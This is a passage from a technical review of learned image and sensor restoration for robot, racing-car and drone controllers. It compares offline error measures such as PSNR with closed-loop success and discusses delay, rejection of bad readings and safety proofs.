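The agreement also depended on the controller and the design of the offline test. With a different path-following controller, the correlation fell to 0.853 and the offline choice was wrong in 18 of the 24 conditions. When the offline test withheld landmark readings for 80 steps, the correlation fell to 0.32 and the choice was wrong every time.

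Raghavan and Singh also fed the controller artificial position errors with the same root-mean-square size, 0.30 metres. The tracking error was 0.25 metres when the artificial error alternated rapidly and 0.64 metres when it was a persistent displacement. The one-variable loop in the background section behaves the same way.

### Evidence from robot policies

Many robot policies map images to actions without a separate front end. Their offline error is the difference between their actions and those in recorded human demonstrations, so selecting policies by this error raises the same question.

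*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared 82 trained policies of four types over 930 attempts by a real arm to put a ball in a basket. Within each type, lower offline error was associated with more success, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success equally well. Across types, the relationship was reversed. The group with the lowest offline error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, mostly because the arm never left its starting position. This failure could not appear in the offline data because the human demonstrator always moved. The comparison across types is imperfect because the test scored some policies further into the future than others.

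Robot policies also show how a system's own actions can remove a protection that exists on recorded data. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained simulated arms on noisy readings of an object's position. In a demonstration, the arm is already heading for the object, so its own position helps to locate the object. The policies learned to use this clue and gave the noisy reading a weight of

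α = V / (V + s²)

where s² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the clue. In one task α was 0.25, so on recorded states a reading error shifted the policy's estimate of the object's position by only a quarter of its size. In operation, however, the arm goes where the policy sends it and provides no independent evidence. All 15 policies that passed the study's checks were more sensitive to a constant reading error in the loop than on recorded data.

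Other studies find that offline error can rule out poor designs but often cannot rank the rest. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 ways of encoding robot actions as discrete symbols. Encodings with a large reconstruction error always controlled the robot poorly, but below a certain error, further reductions did not predict success. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (Abbas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) checked 67 offline measures against about 1,700 trials of a robot hand plugging in a network cable. Only five correlated reliably with success, and only within one family of policies. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted motion was.

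This is partly because action errors of the same size can have different consequences. An analysis in *Tune to Learn* (2026) shows that the same random action error moves a joint further from its intended position when the motor controller is stiff and lightly damped. Policies with higher training loss often performed better in the loop.

Measuring errors where they matter most better predicts a policy's success. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to find the decisive moments in each demonstration, such as grasping or inserting an object, and counted errors only there. It also processed the predicted actions much as the robot would during execution. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. The new measure also identified the best policy in each group whose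 members differed in a single design choice, such as the amount of training data. In real-robot tests, the correlations were weaker and less consistent when different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations.

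## Cameras: restoring images for a racing car and for robot arms

A robot's next action often depends on only a small part of the camera image. A restorer can reproduce the background perfectly but blur the edge of a cup, so its average error is small but the gripper may miss the cup. The score a designer uses for restored images therefore affects both what the network learns to preserve and which restorer the designer later chooses.

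Restored images are usually scored by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the mean squared difference between restored and clean pixels on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). Each 10 dB increase means a tenfold smaller squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Neither score takes the controller into account.

Computer vision researchers noticed before control researchers did that restored images can give worse results than corrupted ones. In *Task-Driven Deep Image Enhancement Network for Autonomous Driving in Bad Weather*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2021) put three existing rain-removal networks in front of a lane detector trained on clean images. The detector was 95.9% accurate on the corrupted images and between 95.2% and 95.5% accurate on the restored ones. Object detection in real bad-weather photographs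 also became slightly less accurate after restoration. They then trained a restorer with a loss that includes the error of the unchanged detector, and lane accuracy rose to 96.5%. Their restorer also had the highest PSNR, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of a better network. They tested only perception, without a vehicle acting on the results.

### A racing car with its controller in the training loss

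In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) placed a repair network between the camera and the controller of a simulated DonkeyCar, a small model racing car. The controller is a neural network that turns each forward-facing image into a steering angle and a throttle command. It learned from clean images to follow the centre line of the track.

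The researchers compared two ways of training the repair network. One, pix2pix, uses pairs of a corrupted image and the clean image it came from. A generator network repairs the corrupted image, while a discriminator network learns to tell repaired images from clean ones. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator succeeds and when the repaired image's pixels differ from the clean image's.

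The other, CycleGAN, needs only a collection of corrupted images and a separate collection of clean ones. It trains one generator to repair images and another to corrupt them. An image that passes through both must end up almost unchanged, which discourages the generators from replacing one scene with another. Only the repairing generator runs on the car.

To keep the repaired images useful for driving, the researchers added a controller loss, which is the difference between the controller's action on the clean image and its action on the repaired one. For pix2pix the generator minimises

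adversarial loss + 100 × pixel difference + 100 × action difference

where the adversarial loss is the part that depends on the discriminator. The researchers would have preferred to minimise the difference between the car's paths, but they had no model of the car's motion, so they used the action at each image instead. The action difference requires pairs, so CycleGAN no longer has the advantage of working without them.

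The experiment used five corruptions: darkness, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), rain, fog and snow. In split A, the repair networks trained on darkness, noise and rain, but not on fog or snow. In split B, they trained on darkness, noise and fog, but not on rain or snow. The baselines included the original controller without repair and a controller retrained on the same three corruptions as the repair networks. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the centre line in metres, where "all" covers clean images and the five corruptions.

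| Setup | A: clean | A: unseen | A: all | B: clean | B: unseen | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no repair | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| Retrained controller, no repair | 1.41 | 2.30 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| CycleGAN | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| CycleGAN with controller loss | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| pix2pix | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
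| pix2pix with controller loss | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 1.66 |

The published "unseen" figure for the original controller, 2.13, is an average over all five corruptions, because that controller had trained on none of them. The table instead averages over the two corruptions that the repair networks had not trained on. By this measure, CycleGAN with the controller loss reduced the error on unseen corruptions by 11% in split A and 19% in split B. Over all conditions, it reduced the error by 32% and 25%, respectively.

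Sobolewski and colleagues conclude that the controller loss significantly improves repair. Their figures support this for CycleGAN, although the gain in split B is small. For pix2pix, the loss improved repair in split B but worsened it in split A. The loss also made the repair network dependent on the controller used in training. The best network in split A was trained with the original controller, and its error rose from 1.39 to 1.93 when it ran with the retrained one. In split B, a CycleGAN trained with the retrained controller had an error of 2.34 when it ran with the original one, which is worse than no repair.

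In fog, too, repairing the images usually made driving worse. The original controller had a lower error in fog (1.14) than on clean images (1.55). Only one of the 24 tested combinations of GAN training and controller drove better in fog than the car without image repair. On clean images, pix2pix without the controller loss raised the error by 72% in split B. Two classical methods, Lucy-Richardson deconvolution and a variational Bayesian filter, made driving worse on average. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

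The study reports no PSNR or SSIM scores. The CycleGAN that led to the best driving in split A produced images with visible fine-grained noise. The researchers think that the controller relied on fine detail in clean images, and that the repair network learned to reproduce this detail because the controller loss rewarded it. They chose GANs partly because diffusion models, which often restore images better, run too slowly for racing. They call their module real-time but give no running time.

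### A transformer in front of robot policies

The Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), the restorer for vision-language-action models mentioned in the background section, has no controller loss. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* describes CRT as a network that cuts the image into patches, compares each patch with the others through layers of attention, and outputs a complete new image. It modifies a standard vision transformer in three ways, to preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels, to encode the position of each patch, and to sharpen attention to local texture. Its developers enlarged an earlier design for 64-by-64-pixel images to handle images of up to 480 by 480.

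CRT also trains against a discriminator. Its generator minimises

10 × pixel difference + 1 × (1 − SSIM) + 0.05 × adversarial loss

Training on pixel difference alone tends to produce blurred images. The adversarial term pushes the output towards sharp, realistic detail, and its low weight limits how far the network can depart from the original content.

The training images came from two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-10 with 10 manipulation tasks and Meta-World with 50. The developers ran an existing policy on clean images, kept one successful run of each task, and corrupted its frames, which gave 48,660 pairs of clean and corrupted images. They trained a separate CRT for each benchmark. The tests used the same five types of corruption as the training: a black square in the centre, Gaussian noise, black lines over 20% or 50% of the image, and blurred spots that imitate water drops.

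The table shows success rates without and with CRT for two policies, the large π0.5 and the small SmolVLA.

| Image | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Black square | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 41% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 28% → 35% |
| Lines over 20% | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41% |
| Lines over 50% | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 21% → 32% |
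| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43% |

The largest recovery is with π0.5, from 2% to 87%, which is close to the policy's clean performance. But with Gaussian noise, CRT lowered the success of both policies on LIBERO. The study lists the drop from 87% to 79% among its recoveries.

SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 percentage points on clean images. The developers suggest that small policies cope less well with the slight changes CRT makes to every image. CRT's training may also contribute, because every training input was corrupted, so the network had no examples of images it should leave unchanged.

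Whether the benefit of CRT outweighs this loss depends on how often the camera fails. If the five corruptions are equally common, SmolVLA with CRT gains an average of 10 points on corrupted Meta-World images and loses 11 on clean ones. Running CRT all the time then improves the overall result only if more than about half of the runs have corrupted images. For π0.5 the threshold is about 3%.

CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per inference, while the policies take hundreds. Its published evaluation includes no image-quality scores and no corruption types that were absent from training. A black square removes the pixels beneath it, so CRT has to infer the missing content from the surroundings and from similar scenes in its training data, which all came from successful runs. If a robot strays from the usual path, CRT will receive images of a kind it has not trained on, the same distribution shift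 that destabilised the flow estimator.

### Keeping only the parts that matter for the task

Fang and colleagues' restorer, ACO-MoE (Agent-Centric Observations with Mixture-of-Experts), is more selective about what it preserves. In simulation, it outputs a repaired image of the robot and the objects it must handle, on a black background. It recovered about four fifths of the score that a controller lost to changing corruption.

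Fang and colleagues use one encoder to summarise the corrupted image and a small router network to choose one of nine repair networks, or "experts", for each frame. The router receives no label for the type of corruption. The chosen expert outputs a correction, which the system adds to the image, and a mask that marks the foreground. The training loss is the sum of the pixel error of the whole repaired image, the classification error of the mask, and the pixel error of the final image with its background removed. Before training, a segmentation model made the reference masks from clean images, using text prompts from a language model.

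An information-theoretic argument supports this choice. A world model, which is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings change, often trains by reconstructing its input. If that input is corrupted, an accurate reconstruction must reproduce the corruption too. Fang and colleagues prove that the model's internal representation then retains at least as much information about the corruption type as the image contains, minus

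ε log₂ K + h(ε)

where K is the number of corruption types, ε is a bound on the reconstruction error, and h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With seven types and ε = 0.01, the deduction is 0.11 bits, out of at most 2.8 bits that the type can carry. The theorem counts a reconstruction as wrong if a single pixel differs, so it describes an ideal case.

On a benchmark that replaces the background with moving video, removing the mask loss from training lowered the score by 57%, and removing the image repair loss lowered it by 10.5%. These drops are partly due to the controller, which had trained on images without backgrounds.

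The same study trained four general-purpose restorers further on the same image pairs, then used each to restore images for the same controller. The best, AdaIR, averaged 547 on eight tasks, compared with 760 for ACO-MoE. Fang and colleagues point out that the general-purpose restorers, unlike ACO-MoE, do not remove the background.

That cannot explain why general-purpose repair was, on average, worse than none for this controller, because the corrupted and restored images both had backgrounds. On the seven tasks that appear in both relevant comparisons, the controller averaged 544 on the unrepaired corrupted images and between 325 and 488 on the output of the four restorers. With the best restorer for each task, the score fell from 822 to 444 when a simulated hopping robot had to stand, but rose from 13 to 388 when a simulated cheetah had to run.

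ACO-MoE helped little when motion blur was the only corruption, raising the average score from 557 to 569. On six kinds of corruption absent from training, the controller kept between 70% and 97% of its clean score. Defocus blur was the worst, and the standing hopper kept only about a third of its clean score. These tests did not include a comparison with unrepaired images, so they do not show how much ACO-MoE helped.

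### Image quality against control

Fang and colleagues measured image quality and action error on the same images for a real robot arm with the π0.5 policy. The policy was trained on full images, so this version of ACO-MoE repairs the whole image and keeps the background. The table uses 256 recorded images for each corruption. The "shift" is the average change in the predicted joint angles from the policy's prediction on the clean image.

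| Corruption | PSNR, corrupted | Shift, corrupted | PSNR, restored | Shift, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 10.2 dB | 0.77° | 36.5 dB | 0.29° |
| Snow | 18.5 dB | 0.64° | 41.9 dB | 0.11° |
| Haze | 20.3 dB | 0.14° | 47.7 dB | 0.03° |
| Rain | 23.1 dB | 0.58° | 41.9 dB | 0.17° |
| Motion blur | 24.4 dB | 1.36° | 33.3 dB | 0.56° |
| Gaussian noise | 26.3 dB | 0.63° | 40.9 dB | 0.23° |
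| JPEG compression | 36.0 dB | 0.32° | 40.5 dB | 0.27° |

Before restoration, PSNR is a poor predictor of how much a corruption shifts the robot's actions. Blurred images score better than dark, snowy or hazy ones, but blur shifts the actions most. After restoration, images with higher PSNR shift the actions less, apart from a tie between snow and rain. One likely reason is that the restored images differ mainly in how much error the same network has left, whereas the original corruptions damage different kinds of information.

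The trials on the arm showed the same mismatch for corrupted images. The arm had to put a cube in a box or a cup on a coaster. Without image repair, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts under strong artificial darkening but in 3 of 40 under motion blur. In the illustrated blur trials, the gripper reached the object but did not grasp it. ACO-MoE raised success under blur to 35 of 40. In a physically darkened room with added noise, it raised success from 0 to 33 of 40.

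On clean images, repair changed the actions by only 0.015°, and the arm succeeded in all 40 attempts with and without it. It probably helps that the network adds a correction to the image, so it can leave a clean image unchanged by adding nothing, and that a tenth of its training images were clean. Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, compared with 116 milliseconds for the policy.

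In training one version, the researchers gave pixel errors on the gripper and the task objects up to five times the normal weight. Under stronger blur, this version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the cup, while the policy without image repair failed in all 10. The weighting improved the PSNR of the task region by 1.1 dB. However, a network of the same size without the weighting succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, and there were too few attempts to show that the weighting made a difference.

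A restored image can also have a high PSNR when the restorer has added details to it. *SafeRestore* (2026) tested image restoration for a detector that looks for defects in industrial inspection. With a learned restorer, which averaged 39.7 dB, the share of positive images in which the detector lost its evidence fell from almost half to 6.7%. But the detector also responded too strongly in 51.3% of all restored images, compared with at most 3.8% for unrestored images and simple interpolation.

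The front ends in this section differ in which errors their training penalises. CRT and plain pix2pix penalise output that does not look like a clean image, as well as pixel errors anywhere in the image. Plain CycleGAN has no paired clean image to compare with, so it penalises unrealistic output and failure to recover the input when the output is translated back. The controller loss penalises only errors that change the action. ACO-MoE's mask and weighting penalise errors on the objects more heavily, regardless of their effect on the controller. The controller loss is closest to the goal of good control, but the racing results show that it can make the restorer unsuitable for other controllers. An object-based loss does not need the controller during training, but someone has to specify which objects matter.

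### Repairing only when something is wrong

Repair can harm clean images, so it makes sense to repair only corrupted ones. One version of the module in *LIBERO-MAX* does this. It passes an image through unchanged unless the estimated noise is at least 12 on a scale of 0 to 255 or blocked areas cover at least 3.5% of the image. Sobolewski and colleagues and the CRT paper both propose a similar switch as future work.

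Another option is to adapt the policy while it runs. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) does this with a method called SALT, which is switched on by a gate whose threshold comes from undisturbed runs. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, SALT raised SmolVLA's average success rate on corrupted images from 74.3% to 79.4%. The success rate on clean images stayed the same on two groups and fell from 80.5% to 79.0% on the third. Because adaptation changes the controller, existing tests and proofs no longer apply.

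### Rejecting bad images

When an image contains too little information to repair, the system can ignore it and act on a prediction instead. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called WISER, for agents that already contain a world model. At each step the world model predicts its internal state, then updates the prediction with the new reading. The "surprise" is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the probability distributions before and after the update. In tests it rose with the amount of noise.

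If the agent has several sensors, WISER looks for a subset with low surprise. It computes the surprise of each sensor alone, then masks the sensors one after another, starting with the most surprising. The agent acts on the subset with the lowest surprise. For seven sensors this takes at most 14 evaluations, while a search through all subsets would take about 128. The agent trains with randomly missing sensors so that it can act without some of them.

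In the CARLA driving simulator, this agent kept high scores when up to five sensors failed, while the unmodified agent's score often collapsed. At least one sensor always remained intact, and several of the "sensors" were top-down maps drawn by the simulator. A real car would have to build such maps from its own sensors, which might be corrupted.

With a single camera, a controller that rejects an image has only the prediction to use instead. WISER reconstructs each image with the world model and measures the average pixel difference from the original. It rejects the image if the difference is at least five standard deviations above the average for normal driving. While WISER rejects images, the agent acts on the world model's predictions. WISER uses the world model's reconstruction to denoise lightly corrupted images. On a four-lane road in CARLA, this method scored highest for all five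 corruption types, ahead of the unmodified agent, a median filter, and a world model designed to suppress noise.

The agent's driving score depends heavily on how it recognises a bad image. With 75% of the images corrupted, an agent using a classifier trained to detect Gaussian noise averaged 572 for Gaussian noise, but −466 for jitter and −578 for glare. When the agent used surprise to reject images instead, it scored lower on Gaussian noise, at 242, but stayed above zero for all five types of corruption. The classifier probably failed because it had never seen the other corruptions, whereas surprise needs no examples of them.

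The researchers also compared two denoisers for the images that the agent accepts. One was Restormer, a general-purpose restoration network, and the other blended each image with the world model's prediction. Blending scored higher in 9 of 10 conditions, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The supplementary material for the conference version of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* reports tests on unfamiliar events, such as an accident or a blocked road. An agent with no special response failed every time. Requiring a conservative response, such as pulling over, reduced the failure rate to 63%, and adding rejection reduced it to 7.7%. According to the researchers, rejection helps because a command to pull over works only if the agent's internal state stays accurate enough to carry it out.

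Rejection works only for a limited time, because errors in the prediction grow without new readings. In the one-variable loop from the background section, if the controller acts on a prediction from an exact model, the estimate follows the same rule as the plant, and the estimation error grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. An initial error of 0.1 exceeds the budget of 5/7 after 11 steps, even with no disturbances. A plant that is stable without control allows more time. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge the drift and reset the agent's internal state when it accepts an image again.

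### Success rates are not proofs

None of these studies proves anything about safety. They report distances, scores and success rates over a limited number of runs, with corruptions the researchers chose. Fang and colleagues calculate that 20 successes in 20 attempts show, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above 86%. The driving studies also cannot rule out that the front end will turn a rare image into a plausible but wrong scene.

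The controllers in this section had no safety proof, unlike the LiDAR racing car's controller in a later section. Such a proof would carry over to restored images only with a limit on how far those images could change the controller's actions, for every state and every corruption that the proof covers. PSNR cannot provide that limit, because it averages over pixels and the studies report it as an average over images. Computing the limit directly would be difficult because ACO-MoE uses 8 million parameters for each image on the robot, far more than the networks in the ARCH benchmarks.

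## Drones: recovering motion-sensor signals in flight

A robot arm can tolerate a slow front end because its policy takes hundreds of milliseconds per decision anyway. A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has much less time. Its controller must constantly correct small unwanted rotations to keep it level, so even an accurate front end can make it crash if its output arrives late.

### Why a drone needs its inertial sensors

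Quadcopters usually run several control loops, one inside another. *Controller Diagrams*, from the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, shows this arrangement. The outer loop compares the drone's position with its target and chooses a tilt and a thrust. The inner loops turn the tilt into a rate of rotation and the rate into rotor commands.

The inner loops need a fresh measurement of the drone's rotation many times a second from the gyroscope, which together with the accelerometer forms the inertial measurement unit (IMU). On the drone that Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) built for *MARS*, a system for tolerating corrupted inertial readings, the IMU gives 800 readings a second. The position sensor gives only 10, and the drone can tip over between two of them.

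Inertial readings are noisy even in ordinary flight. Propeller vibration can hide the true acceleration, as *Motor Angular Speed Preintegration for Multirotor UAV State Estimation* (2026) explains, and software filters that remove the vibration add delay. Outside interference can corrupt the readings much more. According to Meng and colleagues, a drone can then lose track of its tilt within tens of milliseconds and crash within seconds.

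### Why a low-pass filter is not enough

In *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), interference that oscillated much faster than any movement of the drone crashed a simulated drone whose control software ran on a real flight-controller board. When the same control software ran in a simulation entirely in software, the drone withstood most such interference. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, should protect the drones studied, because they respond only to roll signals slower than about 4 cycles per second and pitch signals slower than about 5.

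The researchers traced the difference to sampling jitter. The software should read the sensor every 4 milliseconds, but task scheduling and imprecise clocks shift each reading. On a real drone, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.1 milliseconds. Shifts this small are harmless in normal flight because the drone's motion barely changes in that time, but a fast oscillation can go through much of a cycle.

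Evenly spaced readings of a fast oscillation form a regular pattern with a single frequency, which a filter can remove if it lies outside the band that the controller uses. If the spacing is uneven, the readings vary almost at random. Random noise contains every frequency, including those below 5 cycles per second, which the filter has to let through because the drone's real movements are in that range too. In recordings from a real sensor, the noise left after filtering was stronger than the true signal.

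Two experiments support this explanation. Adding artificial jitter to the software-only simulation made the drone crash, even with less jitter than the real drone had. The researchers also made a real drone hover at two metres and added the corrupted signal to its readings in software. The drone crashed when the signal included jitter but not when they removed the jitter.

### Reconstructing the signal

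Jeong and colleagues then treated the corruption as noise and trained a denoising autoencoder to remove it. An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers, then expands that list back to full length. If it trains on corrupted signals with clean ones as targets, it learns to discard the corruption. Their system, UnRocker, sits between the sensor software and the flight controller. It takes only the latest 256 readings from one axis of one sensor, about a second of data, and returns a cleaned version.

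Training requires corrupted and clean readings from the same moment, which a single corrupted sensor cannot supply. The researchers generated 32.4 million such pairs in simulation with the real board in the loop. Two drone models flew six-minute missions past seven waypoints, both without interference and with interference at four strengths. The flight controller always received the clean readings, so the drones flew normally. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of drone, sensor and axis.

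The table gives the standard deviation of the error on one axis under the strongest interference for two drone models, the Iris and the Solo.

| Signal | Accelerometer (m/s²) | Gyroscope (radians/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, untreated | 56.64 | 2.83 |
| Low-pass filter, simulated Iris | 5.94 | 0.34 |
| Autoencoder, simulated Iris | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| Autoencoder, simulated Solo | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Autoencoder, log of a real Solo flight | 4.08 | 0.10 |

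For the last row, the researchers added the corruption to a 90-second log in software. On this axis, the accelerometer error is about 13 times larger than in simulation. They also tested real interference on a drone with two IMUs, which flew using the unaffected one. The autoencoder processed the affected unit's log only after the flight, so the drone never flew on the recovered signal. It reduced the gyroscope error in that log from 0.71 to 0.044 radians per second.

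Changing the frequency of the interference raised the simulated Iris's gyroscope error almost tenfold on one axis, though Jeong and colleagues consider the result still within the normal range of signals. A more recent network from speech processing had a lower error than the autoencoder on the standard test data (0.17 against 0.29 radians per second for the Solo), but its errors were 23% to 193% larger than the autoencoder's on unfamiliar frequencies and real sensor data. These comparisons measured signal error before either network influenced a flight.

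The standard deviation of the error also does not reflect a constant offset. If a recovered gyroscope signal is always 0.01 radians per second too high, its error has zero standard deviation, but the drone's tilt estimate will drift by 34 degrees in a minute unless another sensor corrects it.

### Accurate but late

Jeong and colleagues delayed the sensor readings in a simulation that included the real board. The drone could tolerate a delay of up to 2.8 seconds for the accelerometer but only 24 milliseconds for the gyroscope. Their autoencoder ran on a separate server, and sending data between the server and the board took 30 milliseconds.

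With the recovered accelerometer signal, the simulated drones visited every waypoint, while those without recovery crashed. With the recovered gyroscope signal, the readings soon began to swing and the drone crashed. Delaying a clean gyroscope signal by 30 milliseconds produced similar swings, so a delay alone could explain the failure. The researchers expect an onboard computer to solve the problem, but they did not test one.

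Offline error does not include this cost, because it compares each recovered value with the clean value from the same moment, however late the result arrives. The one-variable loop from the background section,

next x = 1.2x − 0.7x̂

shows the effect. With an exact and current reading, a deviation halves at every step. If the reading is exact but one step old, the deviation swings back and forth and shrinks by only about 16% per step. If it is two steps old, the swings grow by about 6% per step and the loop is unstable, although every reading was correct when the sensor took it.

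Designers of ordinary filters face the same trade-off. According to PX4's *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency*, even a one-millisecond difference in delay can significantly affect flight. Lower delay also lets the designer raise the controller's gains, which improves performance.

### A second test without the delay

Meng and colleagues trained their own autoencoder of this kind and avoided the delay by slowing the simulation to a fifth of real speed, so that each result arrived within the required 4 milliseconds. Its mean squared error on test data was 0.046 for the accelerometer and 0.005 for the gyroscope. In hovering flights under four kinds of interference, the drones still crashed after an average of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds. Under two of the four, a plain low-pass filter kept them in the air longer.

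One reason Meng and colleagues give for the failure is that their training data came from normal flights with noise added afterwards, so the interference never affected the drone's motion. Once a drone starts to tip because of a recovery error, its true readings no longer resemble the training data. The turbulent-flow estimator failed for a similar reason. Jeong and colleagues also trained on drones that flew undisturbed, so their network may have the same weakness, with the delay hiding it in their test. But Meng and colleagues used only 548,000 training samples, about a fortieth as many as Jeong and colleagues, and were testing a rival to their own method, so their result does not establish how the original network would perform on a fast onboard computer.

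The fourth kind of interference pushed the sensors to the limits of their range. The resulting readings contain almost no information about the real motion, so no denoiser can reconstruct it from them alone.

When the IMU's readings disagree with a separate estimate, MARS ignores them rather than cleaning the signal. A Kalman filter for nonlinear motion computes the estimate from rotor speeds, position and heading, using a physical model of the drone. In simulation, MARS withstood all four kinds of interference. On a real drone it took an average of 0.26 milliseconds to compute, and in a hovering test the drone strayed at most 0.27 metres from its target, compared with 0.05 metres normally. The model is accurate only near hovering, so a moving drone has to brake first.

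### ARMOR: describing the state instead of restoring the signal

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a flight controller for drones with corrupted sensors. Its front end, an encoder, summarises the situation in 20 numbers, called a latent state, rather than trying to recover clean readings. The control policy acts on those numbers. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, a "teacher" encoder receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates. It also receives information that only a simulator can provide, such as which sensor is corrupted, by how much and for how long. With this information it could in principle work out the true reading. Its training loss has three parts:

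reconstruction error + KL divergence + error in classifying the interference

The first part favors latent states from which a second network can rebuild the input. The second keeps the distribution of latent states close to a simple reference distribution, and the third makes latent states differ by kind of interference. The policy learns by trial and error to fly to a goal using the latent state, and is penalized for tilting and abrupt commands.

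A real drone has no access to the simulator's information. In the second stage, a "student" encoder therefore learns to produce the same latent state from the last 200 time steps of sensor data, which is 0.8 seconds in the simulation. It minimises

(difference in latent state)² + (difference in action)² + error in classifying the interference

The second term resembles the controller loss for the racing car because it penalises errors that change what the drone does. The policy does not change in this stage.

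The experiments simulated one quadcopter with errors in five sensors: GPS, gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer (a compass) and optical flow (a camera-based measure of horizontal speed). A mission counted as successful if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal. ARMOR succeeded in 83% to 94% of missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. A policy of the same design without an encoder crashed every time under the GPS and gyroscope errors.

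ARMOR's success rates were only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of the strongest baseline, Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which trains a policy against an opponent that learns to disturb it. RARL also avoided crashes. A third method, which combines a learned policy with a conventional stabilising controller, averaged a 42% success rate. When GPS errors grew slowly, ARMOR's success rate fell to 81% and its average position error rose from 0.1 to 3.2 metres, though it still never crashed. A slowly growing error is probably harder to tell apart from real movement.

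The difference was much larger for interference the policies had not been trained on. In these tests, each policy was trained on errors in one sensor and then flew with errors in others.

| Trained on | Tested on | ARMOR: success / crashes | RARL: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% / 0% | 0% / 60% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% / 10% | 0% / 75% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% / 5% | 5% / 70% |
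| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% / 8% | 5% / 80% |

ARMOR still failed in 30% to 50% of these missions, so training on the right kinds of interference remains important. Dash and colleagues did not fly a real drone.

### What each design demands

The autoencoder has to reproduce the sensor signal at every moment and on every axis, including details that don't affect the flight, while ARMOR's student has to reproduce only what the policy uses. The student's target is easier when the readings contain too little information for a full reconstruction. However, an encoder trained this way may discard information that matters for safety but rarely affects the reward.

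The autoencoder's output has the same units and format as the sensor's, so an existing autopilot can use it without modification. However, a safety proof that assumes current readings no longer applies to the drone once the autoencoder adds a delay. ARMOR's policy accepts only ARMOR's latent state as input, so a manufacturer with a tested autopilot would have to replace the controller as well as add the encoder.

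Both front ends use about a second of sensor history, but the window includes recent readings, so the output need not be a second late. The delay depends on how long the computation and data transfer take. Jeong and colleagues measured this delay and found it too long for the gyroscope. Dash and colleagues report no running time, so their simulated results do not show whether ARMOR would be fast enough on a drone.

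### The error that remains

Neither study gives an upper limit on the error left by the front end. Jeong and colleagues report standard deviations over test data, which are a poor guide to the error at the worst moment of a flight. Dash and colleagues report success rates and leave safety guarantees to future work. A limit on ARMOR's error would also be hard to use in a safety proof, because the 20 numbers have no physical units and the proof would have to translate an error in them into metres or degrees.

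For comparison, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) compute such a limit in *Secure Safety Filter*. They assume that at most a given number of sensors are corrupted, in any way, and that the noise in the others never exceeds a known size. For each possible group of intact sensors, their software finds the states that would explain the group's recent readings. Among the actions that are safe for all of these states, it then chooses the one closest to the controller's own.

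Suppose three sensors measure x directly and report 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90, with noise of at most 0.02, and at most one is corrupted. Only the first two can both be right, so x lies between 0.50 and 0.52. If there are only two sensors, reporting 0.50 and 0.90, either could be corrupted, so the action has to be safe for both values.

Tan and colleagues prove that a system with linear dynamics stays safe as long as such an action always exists. When none existed in their drone experiments, they commanded the drone to stop. The linear model only approximates a real drone, and the method needs enough intact sensors to determine the state. Extra IMUs of the same type may not help because, as Meng and colleagues point out, the same interference can corrupt all of them.

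## A racing car whose proven controllers hit the wall

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, modelled a small racing car together with its laser scanner and proved that ten neural controllers keep the car away from the walls. They then ran the controllers on the real car. In an ordinary hallway, one of them hit the wall in all ten of its runs. In 2023, two of the same researchers and new colleagues put a learned denoiser in front of another of these controllers and proved the combination safe.

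### The car and its scanner

The car is an F1/10 racer, a tenth of full size. It drives at constant throttle through 1.5-metre-wide hallways that meet at right angles. A neural network sets the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way, ten times a second.

The model of the car's motion has four state variables: two for position, the speed v and the heading. The speed settles at 2.4 metres per second, and the heading changes at the rate

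v × tan(steering angle) / 0.45

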